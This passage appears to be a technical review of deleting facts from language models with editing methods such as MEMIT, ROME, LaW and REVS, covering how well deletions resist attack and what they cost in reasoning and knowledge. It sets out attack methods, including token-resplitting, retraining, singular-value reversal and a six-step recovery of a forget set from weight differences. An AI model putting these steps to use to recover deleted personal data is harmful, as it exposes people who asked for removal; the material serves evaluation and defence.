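Some of the results are hard to explain by guessing. Guessing would need an implausibly high baseline to produce the 89% for MEMIT on zsRE or the 99% for false answers on CounterFact. The 18% rate with one attempt is also harder to explain this way than the 38% rate with 20, although a few very common answers could account for part of it. The guessing objection is strongest against the middling rates, which people quote most often.

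The objection also applies to the successful defence. Even a model trained without the fact might sometimes rank "Toorak" highly. If ROME with maximum uncertainty cuts leakage to 2%, it may well have gone below that baseline. The edited model would then fail the retraining standard by leaking too little, and its unusually flat rankings could show an attacker which facts the edit deleted.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) includes a randomly initialised model as a control in an experiment that fine-tuned models on text related to a secret but never on the secret. The edited model gave the secret a probability below 0.0026 throughout, and the random model stayed below 0.016. This control rules out some artefacts, but it would be too weak a baseline for ordinary facts because a random model lacks general knowledge, such as that Australian politicians tend to live in Australia. A model saved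 before researchers planted facts in it, as in LACUNA, would be a better baseline.

The same paper shows how much the result can depend on the choice of test. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from hidden states, still identified the secret in the edited model with a score of 1.000. A trained probe can find traces that the logit lens misses, because the logit lens uses the model's own output matrix and isn't trained to find where a particular fact might be.

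### Editing the ranking directly

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) designed the deletion method *REVS* around the logit lens. They aim to push a secret's tokens far down the ranking at every layer where those tokens rank highly, without choosing a replacement or solving a least-squares problem.

For each such layer, the method works as follows.

1. Find the columns of W_out that the prompt activates most strongly. Ashuach and colleagues call each column a neuron.

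2. Among these, choose the column n that most promotes the target token, judged by its rank in Un.

3. Replace the token's score in Un with a low value, then convert the scores back into a column with the pseudoinverse of U, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

4. Check the token's rank in the new column. The conversion is only approximate, so adjust the score and repeat until the rank is low enough.

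5. Move to the next column until the token's rank in the hidden state is low enough or the number of edited columns reaches a limit.

For Llama 3 8B, the method lowered a token to about rank 105,000 in a column's ranking of the roughly 128,000 vocabulary tokens. It changed up to 45 columns per layer for each email token and up to 130 for social security numbers. Ashuach and colleagues targeted only the two rarest tokens of each secret, since an attacker needs every token in the secret to reconstruct it.

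These experiments were closer to a real privacy request than Patil and colleagues' were. The researchers used email and web addresses that the models had memorised in pretraining, and fake social security numbers that they had taught the models. They also deleted the whole list before testing, though the lists were short, with 50 email or web addresses or about 100 social security numbers.

The attacks were also stricter. They searched the top 100 and bottom 100 tokens at every layer, because a method that pushes an answer to the end of the ranking makes it easy to find there. A token in 30th place out of 100 candidates scores 30, and one outside the list scores 100, so higher scores are better. Each secret gets the score of its better-hidden token at the layer that reveals most. The figures below are averages of these scores, not percentages of secrets that stayed safe, so they can't be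 compared directly with attack success rates.

| Method | Llama 3, social security numbers | Llama 3, emails | Llama 3, web addresses | GPT-J, social security numbers | GPT-J, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, less of the true answer | 30.7 | 63.6 | 34.4 | 97.5 | 79.6 |
| True answer below the top k | 3.1 | 64.3 | 26.3 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 5.2 | 69.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 35.0 |
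| REVS | 98.9 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 81.1 |

REVS was far ahead on two of the three Llama lists but slightly behind on emails. On GPT-J it was about level with the best alternatives. Maximum uncertainty scored surprisingly poorly, given its success with ROME on single facts. This may be partly due to tuning, because Ashuach and colleagues chose every method's settings to balance forgetting against retaining similar secrets, not to resist attack.

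On Llama 3, MEMIT scored the same in this test as at the output alone. So no intermediate layer revealed more than the final ranking did, and the deletion had failed even at the output. On GPT-J, REVS scored 97.2 on emails at the output but 81.1 when the test included every layer, a drop that reflects the kind of hidden trace Patil and colleagues described.

Ashuach and colleagues also report a combined resistance score, which makes the methods look more alike than they are because even unedited models score between 84 and 97 on one of its three parts, a version of the probability delta attack. A more useful part inserts random characters into the prompt before applying the logit lens. On this part, the unedited Llama 3 scored 36 for web addresses, compared with 39 after MEMIT and 80 after REVS.

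REVS predictably does well against the logit lens, since it changes the weights until the logit lens no longer shows the token. Ashuach and colleagues list trained probes and larger deletions among the tests still to be done. REVS also erased much that it was not meant to. After it deleted 50 email addresses from Llama 3, the model could reproduce only 66% of the others it had memorised, and after it deleted 50 web addresses, only 31%. MEMIT did worse on both.

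Longer lists would probably make this worse. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 columns in each W_out, so if every email token needed 45 columns of its own, a layer would run out of columns after about 320 tokens, or 160 addresses. In practice edits can share columns, but scores on email and web addresses still fell as the lists grew.

### The same words, split differently

An attacker can also keep the wording the same and change how the text is split into tokens, the units a model reads. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, normally does so in one fixed way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, "Gobbo" could enter the model as "Gob" and "bo", or as "G" and "obbo". Models can often still understand these alternative splits, even though they were trained only on the standard one.

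Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tested whether deleted facts stay deleted when the prompt is split differently. They edited facts in five open models, including Llama 3 8B and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using six methods and six datasets. They fed each edited model 30 random splits of the original prompt. On average, 38.6% of the splits brought back the old answer. The average was 39% for MEMIT, 34% for AlphaEdit and 43% for Locate-then-Unlearn, a method designed for removal.

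The MEMIT formula suggests that an edit may have little effect when the subject's name ends in a different token, because this changes the subject's key. The rest of the model can still recognise the name and retrieve the answer.

These rates also need a baseline, because unusual splits cause errors even in an unedited model. Baser and colleagues give one, for MEMIT on questions about real authors in Llama 3. The share of splits that produced the right answer fell from 70.1% before the edit to 43.8% after it, so the edit removed less than two-fifths of what this test could recover.

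They also built an attack, called Toketive, that works without the original model or knowledge of the answer. It looks for splits that put the model in a hidden state moderately similar to the usual one, because the edit still applies if the state is too similar and the model loses the fact if it is too different. The attack discards every output that contains the edited answer and counts the rest. The old answer was the most frequent for 61% of facts and among the five most frequent for 75%. With random splits, these figures were 31% and 37%.

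With five candidates, the attack succeeds three times out of four, which is worse for the defender than anything Patil and colleagues found with ROME and "dummy". Part of the difference may come from the task. Most of Baser and colleagues' edits inserted a new answer instead of deleting the old one, and in CounterFact, false answers were also the replacements that left the original most readable. The attack also requires control over the tokens. A company that serves a model through an interface can deny that control by splitting the text into tokens itself, but nobody can enforce this for a model with public weights.

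Toketive also identified which facts had been edited, scoring 84% on F1, which penalises both missed edits and false alarms. It could therefore expose a forget set even if the model didn't reveal it by refusing questions about those facts.

An editor can add the splits that still revealed facts to the next round of edits, much as Patil and colleagues added paraphrases. Baser and colleagues found that this reduced leakage but changed more neighbouring knowledge. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with prompt length, so no forget set could list them all.

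## Testing whether the facts can be restored from the edited weights

Rephrased questions and logit-lens readings don't change a model's weights. Someone with the weights can also change them, for instance by training the model a little further or removing whatever looks like an edit. If this recovers "Toorak", the deletion had only made the fact harder to reach without erasing it.

Wang and colleagues write that, after washing, the erased knowledge "is no longer accessible". They base this on the text the model generates, and in their main experiments they neither examine its hidden states nor retrain it. Even in the generated text, thousands of the Wiki-Latest facts remain.

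### Large deletions, small tests

The hidden-state tests described so far followed deletions of at most about 100 facts, while Wang and colleagues washed up to 40,182. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to that scale in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, where they tried to undo batches of 1,000 MEMIT edits using only the edited weights. But their edits planted false answers rather than deleting facts, and each batch was about a fortieth the size of the largest washing.

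Whether this gap matters depends on why the facts are being deleted. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that stopping the output is enough for copyrighted text, but that personal details also require weakening the internal representation, and hazardous knowledge requires a model equivalent to one retrained without it. It finds that none of the method families it reviews, including localized editing, reaches that last level, and that the standard benchmarks can't certify that knowledge will stay removed if someone retrains the model.

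### Retraining on half of the list

Retraining can be a deliberate attack or the routine fine-tuning that developers do on new text. To measure its effect, a tester has to separate facts that return from facts that the retraining teaches anew. *Mechanistic Unlearning* does this with a design by Deeb and Roger, which splits the forget set in two, retrains the model on the correct answers to one half, and tests it on the other. If the facts are independent, the first half contains no information about the second, so any answers that return in the second half must still have been in the weights.

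Researchers used gradient training, restricted to chosen components, to make two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the edited models for 20 iterations on half of the athletes. This restored as much as 63% of the facts about the other half when they had used causal tracing to choose the components, but only about 20% when they had edited the "fact lookup" layers, the MLP layers in which information about the sport first builds up in the athlete's hidden state.

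With three sports to choose from, guessing would get a third of the answers right. Correcting for guessing lowers the 63% to about 44%. The 20% is below the guessing rate, probably because the model still gave many athletes the wrong sport that the edit had assigned them.

The choice of component can affect robustness, but most of the evidence is against using causal tracing to make that choice. In the same relearning test, training the whole model, all the MLP layers or a random set of components worked nearly as well as training the lookup layers. The methods differed more on a multiple-choice test. After being trained to unlearn the sport of every basketball player, the models still picked the right sport for 85% of the players when causal tracing had selected the components to train, 20% when the whole model had been trained and 11% when only the lookup layers had.

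The relearning test also failed to distinguish the methods on other data. On CounterFact, no version regained more than 7% of the facts. "Mechanistic Unlearning" interprets this as a sign that the attack was too weak. When an edit had relabeled every player of one sport as a golfer, retraining on half of them fully restored the facts about the rest, because half the list is enough to learn the rule.

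None of these experiments used a closed-form update. In Llama 3, the lookup stage covers layers 2 to 8 and published MEMIT settings edit layers 4 to 8, so MEMIT already edits roughly the recommended layers, which is mildly encouraging. However, it changes only one matrix in each of those layers, so it may leave more of the lookup intact than training the whole MLP does.

The test would be simple to run on a washed model. For GPT-2 XL, one would retrain on half of the 26,896 deleted facts and test on the other half, keeping all facts about a person in the same half so that training on one can't reveal another that is being tested. Retraining also teaches the model how the answers are worded ("in Portuguese"), which could raise accuracy by itself, so the test needs a control. The 305,140 Wiki-Latest facts that GPT-2 XL couldn't answer before washing could serve as one. If retraining raised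 accuracy on those as much as on the deleted facts, it would not have recovered anything.

### Rounding the weights

People often quantize open models to run them on small machines, rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. This rounding could accidentally undo a deletion. If an edit moves a weight by 1% of the distance between two neighboring allowed values, the edited and original weights will round to the same value about 99 times in 100.

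The concern about rounding arose with gradient-based unlearning, where many small steps can leave every weight close to its old value. A closed-form update concentrates its change in a few matrices, so the individual weights in them probably move further. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary also move by a full step, which preserves the average change over many weights. A closed-form deletion might therefore survive rounding better, but none of the work discussed here tests this. A developer could test it in an afternoon by rounding the original and edited models to the same precision and asking both the listed questions again.

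### Undoing the edit without the original model

A company might delete facts from a private model and release only the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues show that an attacker may be able to reverse part of the edit without the original weights, the forget set or any training.

Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

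ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. ROME's update is itself a single rank-one piece. If it is large compared with the pieces of the original matrix, it will appear almost unchanged at the top of the edited matrix's list, and an attacker can delete it. In GPT-2 XL, the top piece had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true update, and removing it alone restored the model's original prediction for 87% of edits. In Llama 3 the similarity was 0.20, and the attacker had to remove about 15 pieces to get good results.

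The table shows the best reversal rates on CounterFact. A dash means that Youssef and colleagues did not report that combination.

| Model | One ROME edit | One MEMIT edit | 1,000 MEMIT edits | 1,000 AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | – | – | 81% |
| GPT-J | 80% | – | 59% | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | 75% | 67% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | – | – | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 55% | 47% | – |

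MEMIT edits were somewhat harder to reverse when made in larger batches, but they were still not safe. The attack had to remove more pieces from the edited weights. For Qwen, it worked best when it removed 33 pieces after one edit and 1,065 after a thousand.

These rates probably overstate how many facts an attacker would learn. A reversal counts as successful if the model's next token matches the original model's, even if that token isn't the answer. After "Concha Espina passed away at", the original GPT-2 XL continued with "the age of 84" and the reversed one with "the age of 87", which counts as a success because the first token is the same. Youssef and colleagues also report rates for the number of pieces that worked best on each model, and an attacker who doesn't know the answers would have to guess that number.

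Would the attack work on a mass deletion? In GPT-2 XL, W_out has only 1,600 pieces, and an update for 26,896 facts can involve all of them, so the attacker couldn't remove the whole update without destroying the matrix. But a deletion usually gives every fact the same replacement, while the tested edits had many different ones. Write the gap for fact i as rᵢ = u + eᵢ, where u is the push towards the end-of-text token that all the facts share. MEMIT's update then splits into

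Δ = u qᵀ + E Kₑᵀ(C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹,

where E holds the individual parts eᵢ and q is the sum of the edited keys multiplied by (C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹. The shared part has rank one however long the list is. If it dominates, one piece near the top of the decomposition might carry most of the deletion, and 26,896 deletions could be easier to undo than 1,000 unrelated insertions. That is a conjecture from the formula, and a developer could check it before release by decomposing the edited matrices.

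Jiang, Chen and colleagues made the attack selective in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026). Their method takes the subjects and relations to restore and learns which entries of the top pieces to shrink. They planted 100 CounterFact facts with MEMIT and reversed 50 of them.

| Model | Matches the original model, before reversal | After reversal | Other 50 edits unchanged |
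|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 47% | 82% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 59% | 55% |

The first column is well above zero, probably because the test used reworded prompts, which the edits didn't always affect. Reversal therefore added only 35 to 38 percentage points in each model, less than the second column suggests. Removing the top pieces outright recovered about as much (83%, 63% and 61%), so the selective version gives no advantage to an attacker who doesn't mind restoring the other facts as well. The selective version would be more useful to a developer who had deleted the wrong person's record.

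Youssef and colleagues also tried to read the content of an edit from the weights. For single MEMIT edits, a method trained for this identified the new answer 91% of the time in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral. For AlphaEdit, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. After a deletion, the new answer would only be "dummy" or a refusal, so the relation would reveal more, for example that someone had removed a home address. A simple classifier picked the right relation out of 30 for 65% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. But each relation in CounterFact has its own kind of false answer, such as a city or a language, and the classifier may have relied on that clue, which a uniform replacement would remove.

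### Reading the forget set from the weight change

If the original weights are public, as they are for GPT-J and Llama 3, an attacker can get the deleted answers from the original model without reversing the edit. The attacker only needs to learn what to ask. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can work this out from the difference between the original and edited weights.

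In the form that allows comparison with EMMET, MEMIT's update ends in the factor C⁻¹. Multiplying the update by the key covariance C cancels that factor:

ΔC = R(KₑᵀC⁻¹Kₑ + I)⁻¹Kₑᵀ.

Every row of the result is a weighted sum of the edited keys. MEMIT takes these keys at the end of each subject's name, so they indicate which people are in the forget set.

1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones in the lowest edited layer, and multiply by C. An estimate of C from 100 text samples is good enough.

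2. Count the independent rows, which gives the number of edited facts, N.

3. Run each name on a list of candidates through the original model and measure how much of its key lies in the space that the rows span.

4. Keep the N names with the highest scores.

5. For each name, try a list of candidate relations and choose those for which the edit reduced the model's uncertainty most.

6. Put the resulting questions to the original model.

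The table shows the results for batches of 100 CounterFact edits made with MEMIT. The middle column comes from a simpler attack that compares only the two models' outputs. The last column gives the results with 20 candidate relations allowed for each name.

| Model | Names found from the weights | Names found from outputs | Original answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95% | 88% | 78% |
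| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 68% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 59% | 81% |

The attack can find only names and relations that are on the attacker's lists, and Sun and colleagues made sure their lists included the correct ones. It is fair to assume that an attacker's lists would include them if the forget set covers famous subjects. An attacker targeting private individuals would need something like a telephone directory, but such lists exist.

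These edits inserted new answers, as did those in the reversal experiments. Deleting facts with MEMIT uses the same formula, so steps 1 to 4 should carry over. In step 5, the attacker looks for an edit that made the model more certain, which suits deletions that replace the answer with a refusal or an end-of-text token. LaW and the maximum-uncertainty target are meant to make the model less certain, so the attacker would have to look for a drop in certainty instead.

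The method is weaker when the list of deleted facts is very long. ΔC can't have more independent rows than the value has entries, which is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Up to that number of facts, the edited keys can all lie inside the recovered space, but with 26,896 facts they can't. In GPT-2 XL, the space would also cover 1,600 of the 6,400 key dimensions, so a random unedited key would have about half its length inside it. An attacker could no longer infer the number of facts from the rank either. The attacker could still multiply Δ by each candidate's key and see which outputs moved most, but the work discussed here doesn't measure how well that works on tens of thousands of deletions.

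Sun and colleagues propose a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated people into the update. With K̃ for the mixed keys, the new update is

Δ′ = ΔKₑ(K̃ᵀC⁻¹Kₑ)⁻¹K̃ᵀC⁻¹.

Multiplying by Kₑ gives ΔKₑ again, so the edited facts receive the same change, but the rows of Δ′C now point to the mixture. In Llama 3, the average rank of the 100 true names among the candidates rose from 51, almost exactly what a perfect attack would produce, to 394. The edits' success rate stayed at about 95%. Stronger mixing started to break the edits, and the model made more mistakes about the people used as decoys. The defence should do little against someone who compares outputs, because it is designed to keep the change to the deleted facts.

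### How many facts an audit has to check

An auditor can run a cheap test, such as the logit lens, on every fact in the list. Some attacks take minutes per fact or need a person to judge the output, and for those a random sample has to do. Suppose the auditor attacks 300 of the 26,896 facts deleted from GPT-2 XL and recovers none. If a share p of the list were still recoverable, the chance of such a clean result would be

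(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 0.99% of the facts on the list leak, an auditor who tests 300 of them at random has a 5% chance of recovering none. An auditor who recovers none can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the list leaks, which still allows for about 270 facts in GPT-2 XL and about 400 of the 40,182 in GPT-J. If the auditor recovers 3 of the 300, the upper limit rises to 2.6%, or about 690 facts in GPT-2 XL.

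Tighter limits need much larger samples. To show that fewer than 10 facts leak, the auditor would have to attack about 7,000 facts and recover none. To rule out even one leak at the same confidence, the sample would have to include 95% of the list.

The calculation also assumes that the attack always succeeds when the fact is there. Patil and colleagues' rephrasing attack found only 76% of CounterFact answers when a failed defence had left their probabilities unchanged. If an attack of that strength recovers none of 300 sampled facts, up to about 350 facts could still remain in the model, and more if half-erased facts are harder to find than intact ones. An auditor should therefore run the same attack on the original model first. Even a larger sample can't rule out recovery by a method the auditor didn't try, such as retraining.

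A washed model would not produce a clean result today. LaW left GPT-2 XL answering 19% of the list outright, so a sample of 300 would include about 58 facts that the model still gives without any attack. A more informative audit would sample from the roughly 21,700 facts that the model has stopped answering, and report separately how many of those an attack can restore.

An average over 26,896 facts is of little use to a person who asked for a deletion. James Gobbo's residence could be one of the 270, and the only way to find out is to test that fact directly.

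## Measuring what is lost in reasoning and in other knowledge

Evaluating a deletion requires measuring what the model retains, because destroying the model would also erase every fact in it. Wang and colleagues define reasoning tasks as those that need no prior domain knowledge, such as answering questions about a supplied text or solving mathematical problems. They hypothesise that a transformer's knowledge and reasoning are separable, so that a weight change can remove one and leave the other.

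They noticed that although MLP layers are supposed to hold the facts, changing W_out in those layers also changed the scores on reasoning tests. They therefore propose that MLP layers support both knowledge and reasoning, with some keys and values serving one, some the other and some both, and that attention layers matter less for either.

In that form, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because keys that serve both purposes could explain any amount of damage. LaW also cannot distinguish reasoning keys from factual ones. Its limit protects whatever is common in WikiText, so it protects reasoning only to the extent that encyclopedia articles involve it. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much the washed models lost.

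### Scores after the largest washing

Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy on three benchmarks. The table shows the scores in per cent after they washed Wiki-Latest.

| Model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 51.2 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, LaW | 46.6 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 68.3 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 65.6 |
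| GPT-J, MEMIT | 68.2 | 66.0 | 58.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-J, LaW | 65.7 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The last average differs from the 63.9% in the paper's main table. That figure is probably a copying error, because the three individual scores in the appendix average 63.2%, and the main table's figure matches the CounterFact average to four decimal places. With the corrected figure, LaW lowered GPT-J's average by 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.7.

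These losses are small, though slightly larger than they look. HellaSwag and ARC-Easy offer four choices, so a model that only guesses still scores about 25% on each, and its overall average is about 17%. After subtracting that 17% from the average scores, LaW reduced GPT-2 XL's score by about 8% and GPT-J's by about 5%.

LaW also preserved fluency fairly well. On 1,000 samples of educational web text, it raised log perplexity from 2.66 to 2.75 in GPT-2 XL and from 2.31 to 2.42 in GPT-J. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself rose by 9% and 12%, about 1.5 to 2 times the increase with MEMIT. On LAMBADA, where the word to predict depends on a whole passage, perplexity rose by 25% in GPT-2 XL and 16% in GPT-J, so the web text results may understate losses on harder predictions.

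### Stronger washing costs more

Varying β, the limit on how far LaW may disturb ordinary text, shows the trade-off better than any single result. The table gives GPT-2 XL's average percentage accuracy on the same three benchmarks.

| Limit | After washing zsRE | After washing CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| 1.05β₀ | 51.1 | 49.1 |
| 1.1β₀ | 51.1 | 48.8 |
| 1.2β₀ | 50.9 | 47.7 |
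| 1.5β₀ | 50.1 | 46.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 38.5 |

The zsRE column is the study's best evidence for separation. LaW removed about 1,200 facts, more than 99% of the known ones, and the average didn't change.

The results on CounterFact are less encouraging. At the tightest of these limits, LaW erased about 3,200 facts and lowered the score by 2 points. Loosening the limit to 1.5β₀ erased only about 225 more facts and lowered the score by another 3.1 points. Perhaps the facts that are harder to erase share more of their directions with other abilities. But LaW's objective has no natural stopping point, so some of that drop probably came from changes that didn't help erase any facts.

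### Do these benchmarks test reasoning?

In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible ending to an everyday scene. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions that simple algorithms had already answered correctly. None of these benchmarks requires a chain of deductions, and by Wang and colleagues' own definition, ARC-Easy largely tests knowledge.

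The losses are ambiguous. MEMIT lowered GPT-J's LAMBADA and HellaSwag scores by 0.3 points or less and its ARC-Easy score by 3.3 points, which suggests that the model lost knowledge but kept its language skills. In GPT-2 XL, however, ARC-Easy rose slightly and LAMBADA fell by 2.2 points. Few of ARC-Easy's science questions can depend on edited facts such as where a politician lives or which languages a footballer speaks, so the drop in GPT-J probably came from damage to facts outside the edit list.

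Wang and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic word problems that do require several steps. By the more lenient of two scoring rules, GPT-2 XL solved 2.05% of them (27 correct answers) before washing and 2.12% (28) after LaW had washed Wiki-Latest from it. GPT-J went from 4.25% (56) to 3.79% (50).

Before editing, GPT-2 XL solved only 27 of the GSM8K problems and GPT-J only 56. If we treat the runs as independent samples, GPT-2 XL would have had to lose nearly half of its correct answers, and GPT-J about a third, for the drop to be distinguishable from chance. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that reasoning survived.

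### The same problem with retained knowledge

To check whether washing removes facts outside the list, Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 other facts from Wikipedia and scored GPT-2 XL's answers by QA-F1, the word-overlap measure, where 1 is a perfect match. The unedited model scored 0.085. After washing Wiki-Latest, it scored 0.075 with MEMIT and 0.074 with LaW. They conclude that the two methods preserve unrelated knowledge about equally well.

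The starting score is so low because this set apparently wasn't filtered for facts the model knew. GPT-2 XL knew only 8% of Wiki-Latest, and its average F1 on those known facts was 0.37. If the new set was similar, known facts contributed about 0.03 of the 0.085, and the rest came from wrong answers that shared words with the right ones. The drop of 0.011 after LaW could mean the model lost about a third of the unrelated facts it knew. It could also be noise, since the score rose by 0.006 after MEMIT washed zsRE.

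The neighbourhood prompts, which resemble the erased facts but test other facts, have the same weakness. On the zsRE prompts, the unedited GPT-2 XL scored 0.015, so there was almost nothing to lose. On the CounterFact prompts, GPT-2 XL's score rose from 0.063 to 0.073 after washing with LaW, and GPT-J's fell from 0.067 to 0.058. Meng and colleagues score such prompts only by whether the model rates the right answer as more likely than a particular wrong one. This measure is more sensitive because the unedited GPT-J scores above 80% on it.

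To fix the test, an editor could hold back 2,000 of the 26,896 facts GPT-2 XL knows, erase the rest, and count how many of the 2,000 the model still answers correctly. Accuracy on the held-back facts would start at 100%, as it does on the forget set. The test would also reveal an update that disrupts answers to short factual prompts in general, because the model would then lose the held-back facts almost as often as the erased ones.

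### Facts, arithmetic and logic

Evidence that editing harms general abilities goes back to early 2024, when Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) published *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested edited versions of GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 on eight tasks, including GSM8K, summarisation and sentiment analysis. With MEMIT, scores fell in most cases as the batch of edits grew, even though each model received only one update. Gu and colleagues attributed the losses to excessive weight changes that overfit the model to the edited facts.

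That result shows damage but doesn't identify which abilities depend on the same weights as facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied this by removing whole groups of weight directions from OLMo 2 7B, an open model, without using a list of facts. They sorted the directions by curvature, or how sharply the model's average error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

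They reason that a memorised passage depends on a few weight directions that hardly any other text uses, so the loss averaged over a large body of text looks flat along them. The loss stays curved along directions used by mechanisms that many inputs share, so removing the flat directions should remove memorised material first. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. At each MLP matrix W to be edited, record the vectors a that enter it and the gradients g of the error at its output.

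2. Average the products to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.

3. Rewrite W in terms of these eigenvectors. The coefficient for the pair (i, j) is uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and λᵢμⱼ approximates its curvature.

4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The table shows the effect on other abilities, in per cent.

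| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA, with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |

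The edited model's logical reasoning held up, and in places improved, while its recall of facts got worse. This partly supports Wang and colleagues, but arithmetic declined even more than recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall of common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value.

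In this experiment, logical deduction could be separated from stored facts but arithmetic could not, so "reasoning" is too broad a category for the separation hypothesis. Merullo and colleagues can't say why the two differ. The model may have memorised sums much as it memorises facts, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use.

Averages hide this kind of damage. The edited model lost 22.8 points on object counting, but only 2.4 points on average over the 27 tasks of BigBench-Hard, which include object counting. That average loss is about the same as GPT-J's when LaW washed Wiki-Latest.

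The experiment also suggests that closed-form updates may harm arithmetic. The matrix A is the same kind of average as the key covariance, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit favour changes in directions that ordinary text hardly uses. If arithmetic relies on such directions, the covariance will protect it poorly. The evidence is indirect, because Merullo and colleagues removed directions entirely, and from different matrices and later layers than those MEMIT edits.

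### Mathematics after editing

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and gave it five sets of mathematical problems, from school competitions to olympiad level. Unlike GPT-J, this model reasoned well enough before editing for a loss to be measurable, with an average score of about 53.5%.

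After 10 successive edits with ROME, the average fell by 2.7 points, and after 100 it was close to zero. RECT, which Gu and colleagues designed to prevent such damage by keeping only the relatively largest changes in an update, lost 8.4 points after 10 edits and also collapsed by 100. AlphaEdit barely affected the scores. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the study, reports AlphaEdit averages of 53.9% after 10 edits and 53.1% after 100.

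This result favors closed-form editing. It also weakens the concern about arithmetic, because AlphaEdit restricts its changes to rarely used directions more strictly than MEMIT does. But it provides little evidence about mass deletion, because a hundred facts leave almost all of this model's 14,336 key dimensions free.

Ren and colleagues also asked the reasoning model questions unrelated to the edits. It answered 15.5% correctly before editing and 8.0% after successive AlphaEdit edits. The starting score is low, but the model seems to have lost about half of what it knew on this test, which the edits were supposed to leave intact. It kept its mathematical ability, so the edits did affect knowledge and reasoning differently.

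Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, so a small shift can be large relative to what a direction normally carries. They measure this with

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ,

where cₖ is the shift an edit causes along direction k, and σₖ/√n is the typical size of the hidden states in that direction over n samples. A value above 1 means that the shift is larger than the normal signal.

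This can't be the whole explanation. In the reasoning model, a single edit with either AlphaEdit or ROME pushed Rₖ above 1 in all but one of the 4,096 directions at six of the seven layers examined. Over many edits, higher Rₖ values were associated with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but both the values and the damage grow with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

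### When failure is the right result

A lower score on a reasoning test can reflect successful erasure rather than damage. For example, answering "Which city is James Gobbo's home suburb part of?" requires knowing that he lives in Toorak and that Toorak is in Melbourne, then combining the two facts. Once the first fact is erased, the model should fail, and a correct answer suggests a leak (or a lucky guess, since Melbourne is a large city).

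To tell this apart from damage, a tester can supply the missing fact. Four prompts cover the main possibilities.

| Prompt | Result of a clean deletion | What the opposite result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | no correct answer | the fact is still in use |
| The question after "James Gobbo lives in Toorak" | Melbourne | damaged inference, or an edit that reacts to his name |
| The same text with an invented name | Melbourne | damaged inference, or loss of the Toorak fact |
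| "Which city is Toorak part of?" | Melbourne | loss of a neighbouring fact |

The invented name matters because MEMIT changes the output for the key at "Gobbo" wherever the name appears, even in a text that states the answer. A model that fails the second prompt and passes the third can still reason, but it can no longer use information about Gobbo from the prompt.

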